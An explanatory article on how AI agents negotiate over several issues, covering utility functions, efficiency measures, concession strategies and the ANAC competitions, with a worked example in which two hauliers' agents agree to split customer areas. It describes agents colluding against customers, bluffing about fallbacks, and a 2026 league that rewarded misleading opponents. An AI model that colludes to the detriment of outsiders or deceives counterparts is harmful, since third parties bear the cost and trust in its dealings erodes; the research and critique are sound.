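# How AI agents negotiate over several issues, and when their deals harm outsiders

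## What is automated negotiation over several issues, and who stands outside it?

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program makes, accepts and refuses offers for at least one of the parties. The person or firm that the program bargains for is the principal, and the program is a delegated agent. *Supply Chain Management World* (Mohammad, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, 2019) presents a simulated market in which such agents trade on behalf of factories and mines and negotiate price, quantity and delivery date together. Each term that the parties have to settle is an issue, and a proposal that sets a value for every issue is a package. The number of possible packages grows quickly with the number of issues, and ten issues with four options each give more than a million.

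A contract between two firms can also change what other people pay or what they can buy. An outsider is anyone who is affected by a deal but takes no part in negotiating it and cannot refuse it.

### Two haulage firms at one depot

A small invented case introduces most of the concepts. Haulage firms A and B compete for the same customers and share a depot. Their agents must settle three issues: whose lorries load first, who pays for the upkeep of the yard, and whether both firms keep serving the whole region or split it into two areas with one firm in each. One point stands for the same amount of money, whoever gains or loses it.

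| Issue | Option | A | B | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot priority | A first | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| | B first | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Yard upkeep | A pays | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| | B pays | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer areas | Both serve everyone | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| | Split the areas | 7 | 7 | −12 |

An agent compares packages by means of a utility function, a rule that gives every package a number according to how much the principal values it. The usual form is additive. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, write it as

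u(ω) = w₁e₁(ω₁) + w₂e₂(ω₂) + … + wₙeₙ(ωₙ),

where ω is the package, eᵢ scores the option chosen on issue i, and the weight wᵢ expresses how much that issue matters. The table has the weights already multiplied in, so a firm's utility for a package is simply the sum of three entries. Additivity is a real restriction: as *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) explains, the choice on one issue then has no influence on the value of any other. Actual hauliers might not fit it. A firm that has given up half the region may send fewer lorries to the depot and care less about loading first. Vente and colleagues grant that such simplifications make the computation easier and nearly always cost expressiveness.

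Principals can seldom write down their own utility function, so a delegated agent usually pursues an estimate of what its principal wants. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly tournament for such programs, made this difficulty its main challenge in 2019. Each agent received only a ranking of a limited number of possible agreements, but the organisers scored its deals by the full utility function behind the ranking (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020, *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*). The best agents reconstructed enough of that function to do well.

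If the two hauliers' agents reach no deal, each firm gets 0, which is its reservation value. A reservation value is what a party gets without a deal, and so the least it should accept. Business schools call the fallback itself a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The fallback can change during the talks, as in Mohammad and colleagues' example of an agent bargaining over a plane ticket from Tokyo to California when an earthquake strikes Tokyo.

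### Offers, concessions and logrolling

The protocol is the set of rules for exchanging offers. Under the most common one, the alternating offers protocol, an agent can use its turn to make a proposal, accept the previous one, or end the negotiation. The agent's strategy determines what it proposes. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules of chess and the strategy to the way a player chooses the next move.

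Suppose first that the customer areas are not up for discussion. The two remaining issues, who loads first and who pays for the yard, have two options each, so there are four possible packages. A's agent opens with the best package for A, in which A loads first and B pays for the yard. This is worth 12 to A and 2 to B. B's agent proposes instead that B loads first and A pays, which is worth 3 to A and 11 to B. A's agent then says A will pay for the yard if its lorries load first. This is worth 8 to each firm, and B's agent accepts.

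When A's agent went from 12 to 8, it made a concession, which is a move to an offer worth less to the party making it. How far and how soon to concede is the central question of negotiation strategy. The outcome also depends on the fallbacks. If another depot had offered B a place worth 9 points, B's agent should have refused the 8, and the only package still open to both firms would have been the one giving A 3 and B 11.

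The 8–8 deal, in which A loads first and pays for the upkeep, is possible because the firms care about different things. Loading first rather than second is worth 5 points to A and only 3 to B, while escaping the upkeep is worth 4 to A and 6 to B. If B loaded first and paid instead, A would get 7 and B would get 5. In switching from that arrangement to the 8–8 deal, A gives up 4 points to gain 5, and B gives up 3 to gain 6. A trade in which each side gets its way on the issue that matters more to it is called logrolling. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) gives the condition for it as one agent valuing the first issue more than the second and the other agent the reverse. From B's point of view, A's payment for the yard is a side payment, a favour on one issue in return for agreement on another.

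Agents that settled the issues one at a time could easily miss this. If upkeep is considered alone, the firm that pays for it gains nothing, so neither agent has a reason to volunteer.

### Eight packages and several meanings of "best"

With the customer areas back on the agenda there are eight packages.

| Package | A | B | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, A pays, both serve everyone (**highest total surplus**) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
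| A first, A pays, split the areas (**highest joint surplus**) | 15 | 15 | −12 |
| A first, B pays, both serve everyone | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| A first, B pays, split the areas | 19 | 9 | −12 |
| B first, A pays, both serve everyone | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| B first, A pays, split the areas | 10 | 18 | −12 |
| B first, B pays, both serve everyone | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| B first, B pays, split the areas | 14 | 12 | −12 |

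A package is efficient, or Pareto optimal, for the two sides if no other package makes one of them better off without making the other worse off. This test does not use the customers' column. The three efficient packages are worth 15–15, 19–9 and 10–18 to the two firms, and all three split the areas. No package that keeps the firms in competition is efficient, because adding the split would give each firm 3 more points.

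The joint surplus is the sum of the negotiating parties' gains over no deal. The 15–15 package has the highest, at 30. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that the package with the highest joint surplus is always efficient, but other packages can be efficient too, such as 19–9, which adds up to only 28. They gave efficiency more weight in judging protocols. They reasoned that a self-interested agent generally won't accept less, as A would by taking 15 instead of 19, just to raise the joint surplus.

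*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of bargaining exercises for language models adapted from MBA courses, calls the joint surplus the "total pie". It measures a deal's efficiency by dividing its pie by the largest one available. The 15–15 package would score 1 and the 12–12 package 24/30, or 0.8, so two agents that spared the customers would appear to have wasted a fifth of the available value.

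Another common measure, the Nash product, multiplies the two gains instead of adding them. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, and the package that maximises it is the Nash bargaining solution. The 15–15 package also scores highest on this measure, with 225 against 180 for 10–18, 171 for 19–9 and 144 for 12–12. Multiplication favours balanced deals, since a very small gain on either side makes the product small. Vente and colleagues warn that sums mislead when the two utility functions use different scales. If A's agent counted in units a tenth the size, all of A's numbers would grow tenfold, and the 19–9 package would have the highest sum (190 + 9 = 199, against 165 for 15–15). The 15–15 package would still have the highest product, because every product in the table would grow by the same factor.

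Researchers often treat the Nash product as a measure of fairness, and ANAC has given awards for it. In the 2019 tournament, AgentGG ranked first of 21 agents on its own average utility (0.76) but fifth on the product. The winner on the product, winkyAgent, ranked seventh on its own utility. So the product separates agents that only take a lot from those whose deals also leave something for the other side. This fairness is only between the negotiators. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) scores an agreement by its distance from the Nash bargaining solution. In the haulage case, the 12–12 package would score lower under that method because it is about 4.2 points from 15–15.

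Total surplus is the joint surplus plus the gains and losses of outsiders. Ranking the packages by total surplus changes their order. The 15–15 package has a total surplus of 15 + 15 − 12 = 18, and the 12–12 package has 24, the highest of the eight. In every pairing, the firms together gain 6 points from the split and the customers lose 12.

The result depends on the size of that loss. If the customers had lost only 5 from the split, total surplus would have risen by 1, but they would still have been worse off. So a high total doesn't guarantee that outsiders are unharmed, even though it includes their losses.

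The field's vocabulary can hide the difference. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) defines efficiency as maximising "social welfare", meaning the sum of the valuations of all the agents that exchange messages. In economics, "social welfare" normally takes in everyone affected, so a reader who knows the term from there could easily assume that a high score reflects outsiders' interests too. The standard measures in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) are an agent's average utility, the fairness of the outcome, its distance from the efficient packages and the joint utility of the agents involved. None of these would count the customers' 12 points either, unless the customers had their own agent.

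### Externality and collusion

An externality is a cost or benefit that a deal puts on outsiders, though the harmful kind is usually the concern. The customers' loss of 12 is an externality of the area split. The firms are also rivals over depot priority and yard upkeep, but their agreements on those issues have no externalities in this example.

Collusion is a narrower term than externality. It means coordination between parties who should compete, which raises their profits at the expense of customers, suppliers or rivals. Splitting the areas is collusion because each customer now has one haulier to choose from instead of two. An agreement to load lorries at three in the morning would create an externality, because the neighbours would lose sleep, but it would not be collusion, because the two firms would compete for customers as hard as before.

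Firms can also arrive at the split without any agreement. If A's agent detects that B stops bidding for jobs in the north whenever A stays out of the south, and both keep to the pattern, the result for customers is the same as if the firms had signed a deal. Economists call this tacit collusion. Competition law applies its own tests for collusion rather than the everyday definition.

Researchers have used collusion as a design exercise in automated negotiation. In ANAC's 2019 supply-chain league, agents ran simulated factories, and in one track the organisers encouraged entrants to make their agents collude for profit, for example by cornering the market. The basic track allowed at most one copy of each submitted agent per simulation, a limit the collusion track removed. Six agents took part in both tracks. The buyers of the finished goods were programs supplied by the organisers, so no real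 customer lost anything.

Negotiation protocols can include more than two agents. Vente and colleagues describe a version of alternating offers in which each of several agents may accept the latest proposal or make a new one. If the haulage customers had an agent in such a negotiation, with a reservation value of 0 and the power to refuse, it would reject all four packages that split the areas. The 12–12 package would then be efficient for all three parties. The customers are outsiders because nobody included them in the negotiation, and the two firms have little reason to include them, as each earns 3 points more without them.

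### How the field developed

Bargaining theory predates the programs. Nash derived his solution from a set of axioms in 1950. Albayaydh and Zhao recount that in 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same outcome by analysing two players who take turns making offers and who lose something when agreement is delayed.

Aydoğan and colleagues trace automated negotiation to the 1980s and its formal treatment to the 1990s. According to Zlotkin and Rosenschein, some early researchers used negotiation to assign tasks within a single system that had an overall goal. Others, themselves included, studied agents that serve "truly distinct parties", each with its own utility function, and deliberately left any global notion of utility out of the design. Delegated agents belong to this second tradition.

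Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory does include side effects. In one of their examples, a husband who drives to work leaves his wife without the car. But she is a party to the joint plan and can bargain over it, unlike a customer of the two hauliers.

In 1998 Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings published formulas that compute an agent's next offer from the deadline and the other side's behaviour. As such programs multiplied, researchers began comparing them on GENIUS, an open-source platform that runs agents against each other on the same problems. ANAC has taken place every year since 2010. ANAC (2026) has announced the 18th edition for August 2027 in Kyoto. In one league, agents will bargain against people and may add written messages to their offers. In a new league, an agent and a person will form a team against a third party.

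For most of this history, agents exchanged little besides structured proposals, but agents built on large language models bargain in ordinary language. In PieArena, two negotiators, each with a private utility function and a private fallback, write each other free-form messages for up to six rounds. If they agree, software turns the final terms into payoffs. The concepts from the haulage example apply unchanged, although a language-model agent may receive its principal's wishes only as a few paragraphs of instructions.

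That was roughly the arrangement in *Project Deal*, a one-week trial that the AI company Anthropic ran at its San Francisco office in December 2025. The company's language model, Claude, interviewed employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents with $100 each to spend then wrote the listings and haggled. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* adds that the agents did this without checking back with the 69 participants, who stepped in again only to hand over the goods. The agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, agents traded books for employees at six offices. Selling a snowboard or swapping a paperback between colleagues affects few outsiders.

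Commercial use may be less contained. Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a Google standard that lets one company's agent find another's, delegate work to it and negotiate with it. The standard governs how messages travel but doesn't require the resulting bargain to be efficient or fair, even for the two sides. Loupia (2026) reported in October, in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party. Unlike outsiders, an opposing party has someone in the negotiation who can refuse the deal.

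## How does an agent decide how much to concede, and when?

The alternating offers protocol lets each agent's strategy decide how much to concede and when, so an agent can repeat the same demand every turn until time runs out. If both agents do this, they can fail to reach a deal even when every possible package would leave both sides better off than no deal, as all eight would have in the haulage case.

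The rules of the monotonic concession protocol partly determine how agents concede. As *A negotiating protocol for group decision support systems* (2021) describes it, each agent starts by proposing the package that is best for itself. If the proposals satisfy them, the talks end. Otherwise, at least one agent has to make a new proposal that gives the other side more and itself less. In the usual version, agents can't take back concessions, and the talks end without a deal if neither agent concedes in a round. The number of possible packages is finite, so the talks must eventually end.

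### Zeuthen's rule

That still leaves open which of the two agents should move. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed comparing how much each has to lose. Each side works out a ratio, which *Regime-Uncertain Data Transactions* (2026), a study of software agents that trade data, calls its risk:

risk = (value of own offer − value of the other side's offer) / value of own offer,

with both values taken from that agent's own utility function. The top line is what the agent gives up by accepting the other side's offer. The bottom line is what it gives up if the talks collapse, assuming a reservation value of 0. (If the reservation value is something else, the agent first subtracts it from both values.) A ratio close to 1 means that giving in would be almost as bad as having no deal, so the agent has little to fear from a breakdown and holds firm. The agent with the lower ratio has more to lose,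 and it concedes. It concedes the least that will make its opponent's ratio the lower one. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026), which borrows the idea for agents that regroup the parts of a large program, gives the reasoning: an agent should concede only when that costs less than breaking off, and then by no more than necessary.

In the haulage case, A opens with the 19–9 package (A's points come first) and B with 10–18. By giving in, A would lose 9 of its 19 points, a risk of 0.47, and B would lose 9 of its 18, a risk of 0.50. A's risk is lower, so A has to concede, and only the 15–15 package would make B's risk lower than A's. With that offer, A's risk is 5/15, or 0.33, and B's is 3/18, or 0.17. B therefore concedes next and agrees to 15–15.

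This is also the package with the highest Nash product, and a little algebra shows why. Say that A's offer gives the two firms a₁ and b₁, and B's offer gives them a₂ and b₂. A has the lower risk when

1 − a₂/a₁ < 1 − b₁/b₂, which is the same as a₂b₂ > a₁b₁.

The agent whose offer has the smaller product always has to concede, and its concession is large enough only when its new offer has a larger product than the opponent's. The highest product offered so far keeps rising until no package can exceed it. The implementation in *Regime-Uncertain Data Transactions* found the Nash point when its developers tested it on a frontier of 400 possible deals.

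The rule doesn't depend on time, so a deadline has no effect unless it arrives before the agents agree. Bluffing can change the result, because each agent needs the other's numbers. B's agent could falsely claim that a different depot had offered it a place worth 10 points. Subtracting that fallback from B's score gives 15–15 a product of 15 × 5 = 75 and 10–18 a product of 10 × 8 = 80. A's agent would then concede the 10–18 package, and B would gain 3 points. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a mechanism stable if no designer has a reason to build an agent that departs from the recommended strategy. They studied a related problem in which agents declare before the talks how much their goals are worth to them, and nobody can check the declarations. Of their two mechanisms for this problem, the strict one was more stable and the tolerant one more efficient.

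### Conceding by the clock

The best-known rule from the 1998 work of Faratin, Sierra and Jennings needs no information about the other side. The agent sets itself a target, the least it will settle for at the moment, and lowers it as the deadline approaches:

target = minimum + (1 − F(t)) × (maximum − minimum)

F(t) = k + (1 − k)(t/T)^(1/β)

Here t is the current round and T is the deadline. The maximum is the value of the agent's best package, and the minimum is usually its reservation value. The constant k is the share of the range that the agent gives away at the start, so an agent with k = 0 opens with its best package.

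β determines the shape of the curve. When β is 1 the target falls in a straight line. An agent with β below 1 concedes late, and negotiation researchers call it a Boulware agent, after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it wage offers. An agent with β above 1 concedes early and goes by the name of Conceder. Halfway to the deadline, with k at 0, an agent with β = 0.5 has given up 25% of its range, one with β = 1 has given up 50%, and one with β = 2 about 71%.

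Suppose both hauliers' agents use β = 1, k = 0, a minimum of 0 and a deadline of ten rounds. A's target then falls from 19 to 0 and B's from 18 to 0. A goes first in each round. An agent accepts any offer that meets its target. Otherwise it looks at all packages at or above its target and proposes the one that is best for the other side. (It has to estimate which one that is, a problem that the next section takes up.)

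| Round | A's target | A's move | B's target | B's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | offers 19–9 | 16.2 | offers 10–18 |
| 2 | 15.2 | offers 19–9 | 14.4 | offers 15–15 |
| 3 | 13.3 | accepts 15–15 | | |

B's offer in round 2 misses A's target by only 0.2 points, and A accepts it a round later. If both agents use β = 0.5 instead, their targets in round 4 are 15.96 and 15.12, still slightly too high. In round 5 the targets drop to 14.25 and 13.5, A offers 15–15 and B accepts. They reach the same deal two rounds later than before, but lose nothing by conceding late because this example has no penalty for delay.

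The customers lose out either way. Both firms gain from splitting the areas, so the best package for the other side always includes the split, and the agents never get as far as proposing 12–12.

B does worse if only A is stubborn. With β = 0.5 for A and β = 2 for B, A offers 19–9 three times, and B accepts in round 3, when its target has fallen to 8.1. An agent for A that never conceded would get the same 19–9 in round 5 from a B with a linear target. With β = 0.5, B would hold out against this opponent until round 8 and then accept. Conceding late only postpones the loss, since B's target still reaches its minimum by the deadline and an opponent who knows this can wait. B could protect itself with a higher minimum, but then it might get no deal.

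*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this trade-off. It simulates a freight broker that haggles with carriers over one issue, the price of a load, for up to ten rounds. The carriers were five scripted types, among them a hardliner, one that opens very high and then barely moves, and one that gives almost nothing until round 7. The researchers ran each broker strategy through 21,000 negotiations. Savings are the share of the price range that the broker keeps, averaged over completed deals only. The last column multiplies the other two, which counts a failed negotiation as a saving of zero.

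| Broker's strategy | Deals closed | Savings per deal | Savings per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late conceder (β = 0.6) | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.477 |
| Linear (β = 1) | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.473 |
| Early conceder (β = 2) | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.460 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.462 |

The late conceder is slightly ahead. Brokers may also see a failed negotiation as worse than saving nothing, because the load still has to travel. If each failure costs more than about a third of the price range, the early conceder does best of the four. The hardliners walked out in round 8 unless the broker had already come 60% of the way. The late conceder and the linear strategy closed no deals with them, while the early conceder closed 10.8%.

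All the loads were synthetic, and the broker's target price changed once during every negotiation, as it might when fuel prices jump. Such a change can make the formula produce a worse offer than the previous one, which Nguyen and colleagues say carriers take as bad faith. Their own strategy finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer and continues from there, or holds its offer if that is already above the new target. It also sets β by the size of the margin, conceding early when the margin is small and late when it is large.

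This strategy never withdrew an offer, but it reached a deal in only 65.1% of negotiations. Its savings averaged 0.690 per deal and 0.449 across all negotiations, the latter less than any strategy in the table. The simulation may understate how well it would do against real carriers, who might take offence at a withdrawn offer. Four of the five simulated carrier types couldn't, because they followed fixed concession curves.

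### Conceding in reply

An agent using tit-for-tat concedes about as much as its opponent has just conceded, instead of basing its concessions on the time left. That makes it hard to exploit, but two cautious agents can copy each other's tiny concessions until the deadline. In Nguyen and colleagues' more generous version, when the carrier had hardly moved, the broker had a 30% chance of making a larger concession unprompted. This got it deals with 26.1% of the hardliners, the best result of any formula-based strategy. It reached deals with 6.5% of the carriers that opened high and then came down slowly, compared with 50.8% for the early conceder.

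MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) is simpler still. As *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* describes it, the agent lists all packages from best to worst for itself. If the opponent has made at least as many different offers as the agent has, the agent proposes the next package on the list. Otherwise, it repeats an earlier offer. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for itself as the worst package it is currently willing to propose. The agent needs only its principal's ranking of the packages, with no deadline, parameters or model of the opponent.

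Two MiCRO agents would settle the haulage case quickly. A offers 19–9, B offers 10–18, A offers 16–6, B offers 15–15 and A accepts. (B values 7–15 and 15–15 equally, so it might offer 7–15 first, but then A would propose 15–15 and B would accept.) A's second offer, 16–6, would have kept both firms competing for every customer. A proposes it only because MiCRO ignores what the other side wants, and B turns it down because it would get only 6 points.

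If A keeps repeating 19–9, B's MiCRO agent makes two different offers and then stops conceding. Both firms end up with 0, so A gains nothing by being stubborn.

MiCRO came ninth of 19 entrants in ANAC's 2022 tournament and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis found that it was the strongest 2022 entrant by another measure, because it formed the best empirical Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching to another of the submitted agents while everyone else keeps theirs. MiCRO's inventors see its success as a criticism of the competition. If a strategy that learns nothing about its opponent does this well, the test problems may be too easy to show what the sophisticated agents can do.

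In a negotiation with three parties, an agent that makes a new offer whenever any opponent does can be exploited. Two such agents will keep conceding in reply to each other while the third concedes nothing, and one of them may eventually make an offer that suits the third agent very well and both of them badly. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* therefore has each agent wait for whichever opponent has made the fewest new offers. This rule caused a deadlock in which one agent kept accepting a proposal that another kept rejecting, and no one made a new one. The paper fixed this by counting the acceptance of a new package as a concession too.

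### Choosing the best sequence of offers

All the rules so far assume some pattern of concession. In *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) work out which pattern is best for an agent that can make a limited number of offers and has estimated how likely the opponent is to accept each package.

Let uᵢ be the agent's utility for its i-th offer, aᵢ the probability that the opponent accepts it, and rv the agent's reservation value. The expected utility of a sequence of k offers is

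EU = u₁a₁ + (1 − a₁)u₂a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)u₃a₃ + … + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₖ)rv.

Each offer counts only if the opponent has rejected all the earlier ones, and the reservation value counts only if it has rejected everything.

In their example, Bo and Ace are choosing a restaurant, and Bo makes the proposals.

| Restaurant | Bo's utility | Chance that Ace accepts | Expected utility, no fallback | Expected utility, fallback of 0.2 |
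|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

If Bo has time for one proposal and nothing to eat at home, the best proposal is fast food. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, the best proposal is sushi, because Bo loses less from a rejection and can risk asking for more.

Checking every possible sequence of offers quickly becomes impractical as sequences get longer. A thousand packages and ten rounds allow 10³⁰ sequences. Florijn and colleagues' algorithm, MIA-RVelous, instead builds the list one offer at a time, keeping it sorted from the agent's favourite package downwards. At each step it tries adding every remaining package and selects the one that raises expected utility the most. Florijn and colleagues prove that this produces the best possible sequence. The number of steps grows with n²D,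 where n is the number of packages and D the number of rounds, so the same problem takes on the order of ten million steps.

Suppose Bo has three proposals and still has the freezer meal. The algorithm picks sushi first, as in the table. Adding Italian raises the expected utility to 0.436, while adding fast food would raise it only to 0.412, so Italian comes second. Adding fast food third brings the total to 0.479. In the opposite order, the same three proposals would be worth only 0.310, because Ace would probably accept fast food at once and Bo would never get to ask for anything better. The move from ambitious to modest offers therefore results from the calculation, whereas the clock-based formula assumes it. The fallback also affects which offers make the list. With only two proposals, Bo should try sushi and then Italian if the freezer meal is available, but sushi and then fast food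 if the freezer is empty.

The proof assumes that acceptance probabilities stay the same throughout the talks. A real opponent may become more willing to accept as the deadline nears, or less willing after seeing Bo's offers improve. Bluffing works by changing an agent's estimates of these probabilities. If Ace has already convinced Bo that Ace dislikes sushi, and Bo lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1, a single sushi proposal is worth 0.27 and Bo will suggest Italian instead. An opponent that has refused everything in the past can lower all of an agent's estimates.

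### What the Automated Negotiation League asked for

The Automated Negotiation League is the part of ANAC in which agents negotiate in pairs, and its organisers change the task every year. In 2024, each agent knew its opponent's utility function but not its opponent's reservation value, the least the opponent would accept (ANAC, *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024*, 2023). The task was largely to guess that value, because an agent that knows it can wait and offer slightly more at the end.

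Most of the 21 teams waited to concede. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rules did not penalize delay. The winner, Shochan, was more flexible and conceded gradually to look for common ground when a concession would help its opponent more than it hurt Shochan. According to the ANAC (2024) results, Shochan scored 0.4051 on its own gains, barely ahead of UOAgent's 0.4038, while the last of the ten finalists scored 0.2541. It also won the prize for deals close to the Nash point, with a score of 0.8847. So a good agent could be willing to concede without leaving its principal worse off.

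*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which one agent negotiated with several opponents in turn, and its reward depended on the combination of deals. A job hunter, for example, got the value of the best job offer, and a buyer wanted ten items in total from several sellers. Each deal changes what the next one is worth, so the agent's fallback in the current talks depends on how the later ones will go. Two agents tied for first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals, cut off at a fixed depth to save time. SAC Agent acted as if there would be no further deals and used the clock-based approach, except that a reinforcement-learning model set the speed of concession. So looking ahead was not necessary to win, perhaps because there were too many combinations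 for many of the agents that tried it to handle.

The 2026 league rewarded deception directly. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) illustrates this with two people dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. If Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can present giving them up as a concession and get all the cherries and apples in return, and Bart will think he has done well.

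An agent's score had two parts. The first was its gain over its reservation value, as a share of the largest gain it could have made. For the second, each agent submitted an estimate of how its opponent ranked the packages, and the two agents divided one extra point according to whose estimate was more accurate. An agent therefore did best by judging its opponent's preferences correctly while misleading the opponent about its own. Both agents knew the deadline, which was a fixed number of rounds.

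The league ended in Bremen on 20 August 2026. ChangAgent led the regular tournaments before the final with 5,154 points, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). Simple late concession was competitive earlier in the season. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) records a small trial in May with five agents and 700 negotiations. A plain Boulware agent, which concedes late, came first with an average of 5,075, followed by the organisers' default agent with 4,862 and a linear agent with 4,839. The Boulware agent's scores were extremely uneven, with 0 in at least a quarter of its negotiations and the maximum of 10,000 in at least another quarter. The default agent never scored below 446.

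## How do two agents find an efficient deal among many issues?

The hauliers' agents can list and compare all eight packages, but ten issues with five options each would give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. The MIA-RVelous algorithm, which plans the best sequence of offers, would need close to 10¹⁵ steps for ten rounds with that many packages. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) says that a typical contract may have tens to hundreds of issues. Fifty yes-or-no issues already make about 10¹⁵ possible contracts.

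With additive utility, an agent needs only 50 scores, one for each option on each issue. It finds its own best package by choosing the option with the highest score on every issue. Anyone who had both agents' scores on a common scale could find the package with the highest joint surplus just as easily, by adding the two scores for each option and choosing the option with the highest total on every issue. But each agent knows only its own scores and has good reason to keep them private.

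### One issue at a time, or all at once

In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Shaheen Fatima, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings compare three procedures. Agents can settle the issues one after another, settle them in parallel but separately, or make offers on the whole package, which the other side must accept or refuse whole. In their model, each issue is a pie of size 1 that two agents divide. The agents take turns making offers before a deadline, and the pies shrink after every round.

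One of their examples has three pies and two rounds, and the pies shrink to half their size after the first round. The agent that moves first values the whole pies at 1, 2 and 3 points. The responder values them at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the talks reached the second round, the responder would make the last offer and could keep everything that was left, which it would value at half of 1.75, or 0.875. The first mover therefore has to offer it at least that much in the first round.

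The first mover wants to lose as little as possible when it gives up those points. It loses 1 point for each point the responder gets from the first pie, 4 for each point from the second and 12 for each point from the third. It therefore offers seven-eighths of the first pie and keeps everything else. If the agents divide every pie separately, the first mover has to give up half of each one, including the third, which the responder hardly wants.

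| Procedure | First mover | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| All three pies separately | 3.000 | 0.875 |
| First two together, third separately | 3.750 | 0.875 |
| All three as a package | 5.125 | 0.875 |

The responder gains nothing from packaging here, because the first mover keeps the whole improvement. If the responder moved first, packaging would raise its share from 0.875 to 1.5 and leave the other agent with 3. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings argue that in their model generally, for a given first mover, neither agent does worse with a package than with separate talks, and the package deal is efficient for the two sides. Settling the issues one after another is the worst procedure for both agents, because the later pies shrink while they settle the earlier ones.

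The efficiency result relies on linear utilities. With nonlinear ones, the agents may have to use an approximate search, which can miss the efficient deals. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* also discusses a 1996 model by Bac and Raff with no deadline, in which one agent doesn't know how impatient the other is. Under some conditions in that model, settling the issues in sequence is better.

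The choice of procedure makes no difference to the hauliers' customers, because the two agents would agree to split the areas even if they discussed that issue separately.

### Trading without conceding

An agent can also look for a better package without conceding anything. *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002) describes one method. The agent considers all the packages worth exactly as much to it as its last offer, which form its indifference curve, and proposes the one most similar to the other side's last offer. The other side would presumably accept its own last offer, so it has a fair chance of accepting something close to it.

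Suppose that A's agent has offered 19–9, in which A loads first, B pays for the yard and the firms split the areas. B's agent is holding out for 15 points. Two packages would give it that:

- 7–15, in which B loads first, A pays and both firms serve everyone;
- 15–15, in which A loads first, A pays and the firms split the areas.

The first package differs from A's offer on all three issues and the second on only one, so B's agent proposes the second, 15–15. A gets 8 points more than it would from 7–15, and B gets 15 either way. The customers lose 12 because B's agent, following the similarity rule, kept the split from A's offer.

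When there are too many packages to list, Faratin and colleagues work from the opponent's offer towards the indifference curve:

1. The agent calculates how far the opponent's last offer falls short of its own last offer, in its own utility, and divides the shortfall into equal steps.
2. It generates several random variations on the opponent's offer, each worth one step more to itself.
3. It keeps the variation that is most similar to the opponent's offer and generates the next variations from that one.
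4. It stops when it reaches the indifference curve, and proposes the package it has found.

The average computing time grows only in proportion to the number of issues. In their example, a car dealer has offered a green car for £27,000 with delivery in ten weeks, and the customer has asked for a yellow one for £21,000 at once. With a single step and three variations, the dealer's agent might generate these packages, all worth the same to the dealer:

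| Colour | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | £28,132 | 5 weeks |
| Red | £26,568 | 12 weeks |
| Violet | £28,506 | 7 weeks |

The yellow car gets the highest similarity score, narrowly ahead of the red one, because it matches the colour the customer asked for and comes sooner. It also costs £1,132 more than the dealer's first offer, so a customer who cares mainly about money would find it worse than that offer and prefer the red car. The weight on each issue in the similarity score should reflect how much that issue matters to the opponent, but the dealer in the example uses its own weights.

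The method also needs several packages that an agent values equally. All eight haulage packages have different values for A, so A's agent would have no equally good alternative to offer. An issue that can vary continuously, such as price, usually solves this.

### Estimating the other side's priorities

An agent can estimate those weights from the opponent's offers. The simplest way is to count how often the opponent repeats an option on each issue. If it keeps asking for the same option on one issue while varying the others, that issue probably matters most to it.

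Suppose B's agent begins with its best package and works down its list. Its first three offers are then worth 18, 15 and 15 to B.

| | Depot priority | Yard upkeep | Customer areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | B first | A pays | Split |
| Second offer | B first | A pays | Both serve everyone |
| Third offer | A first | A pays | Split |
| Most frequent option | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Estimated weight | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
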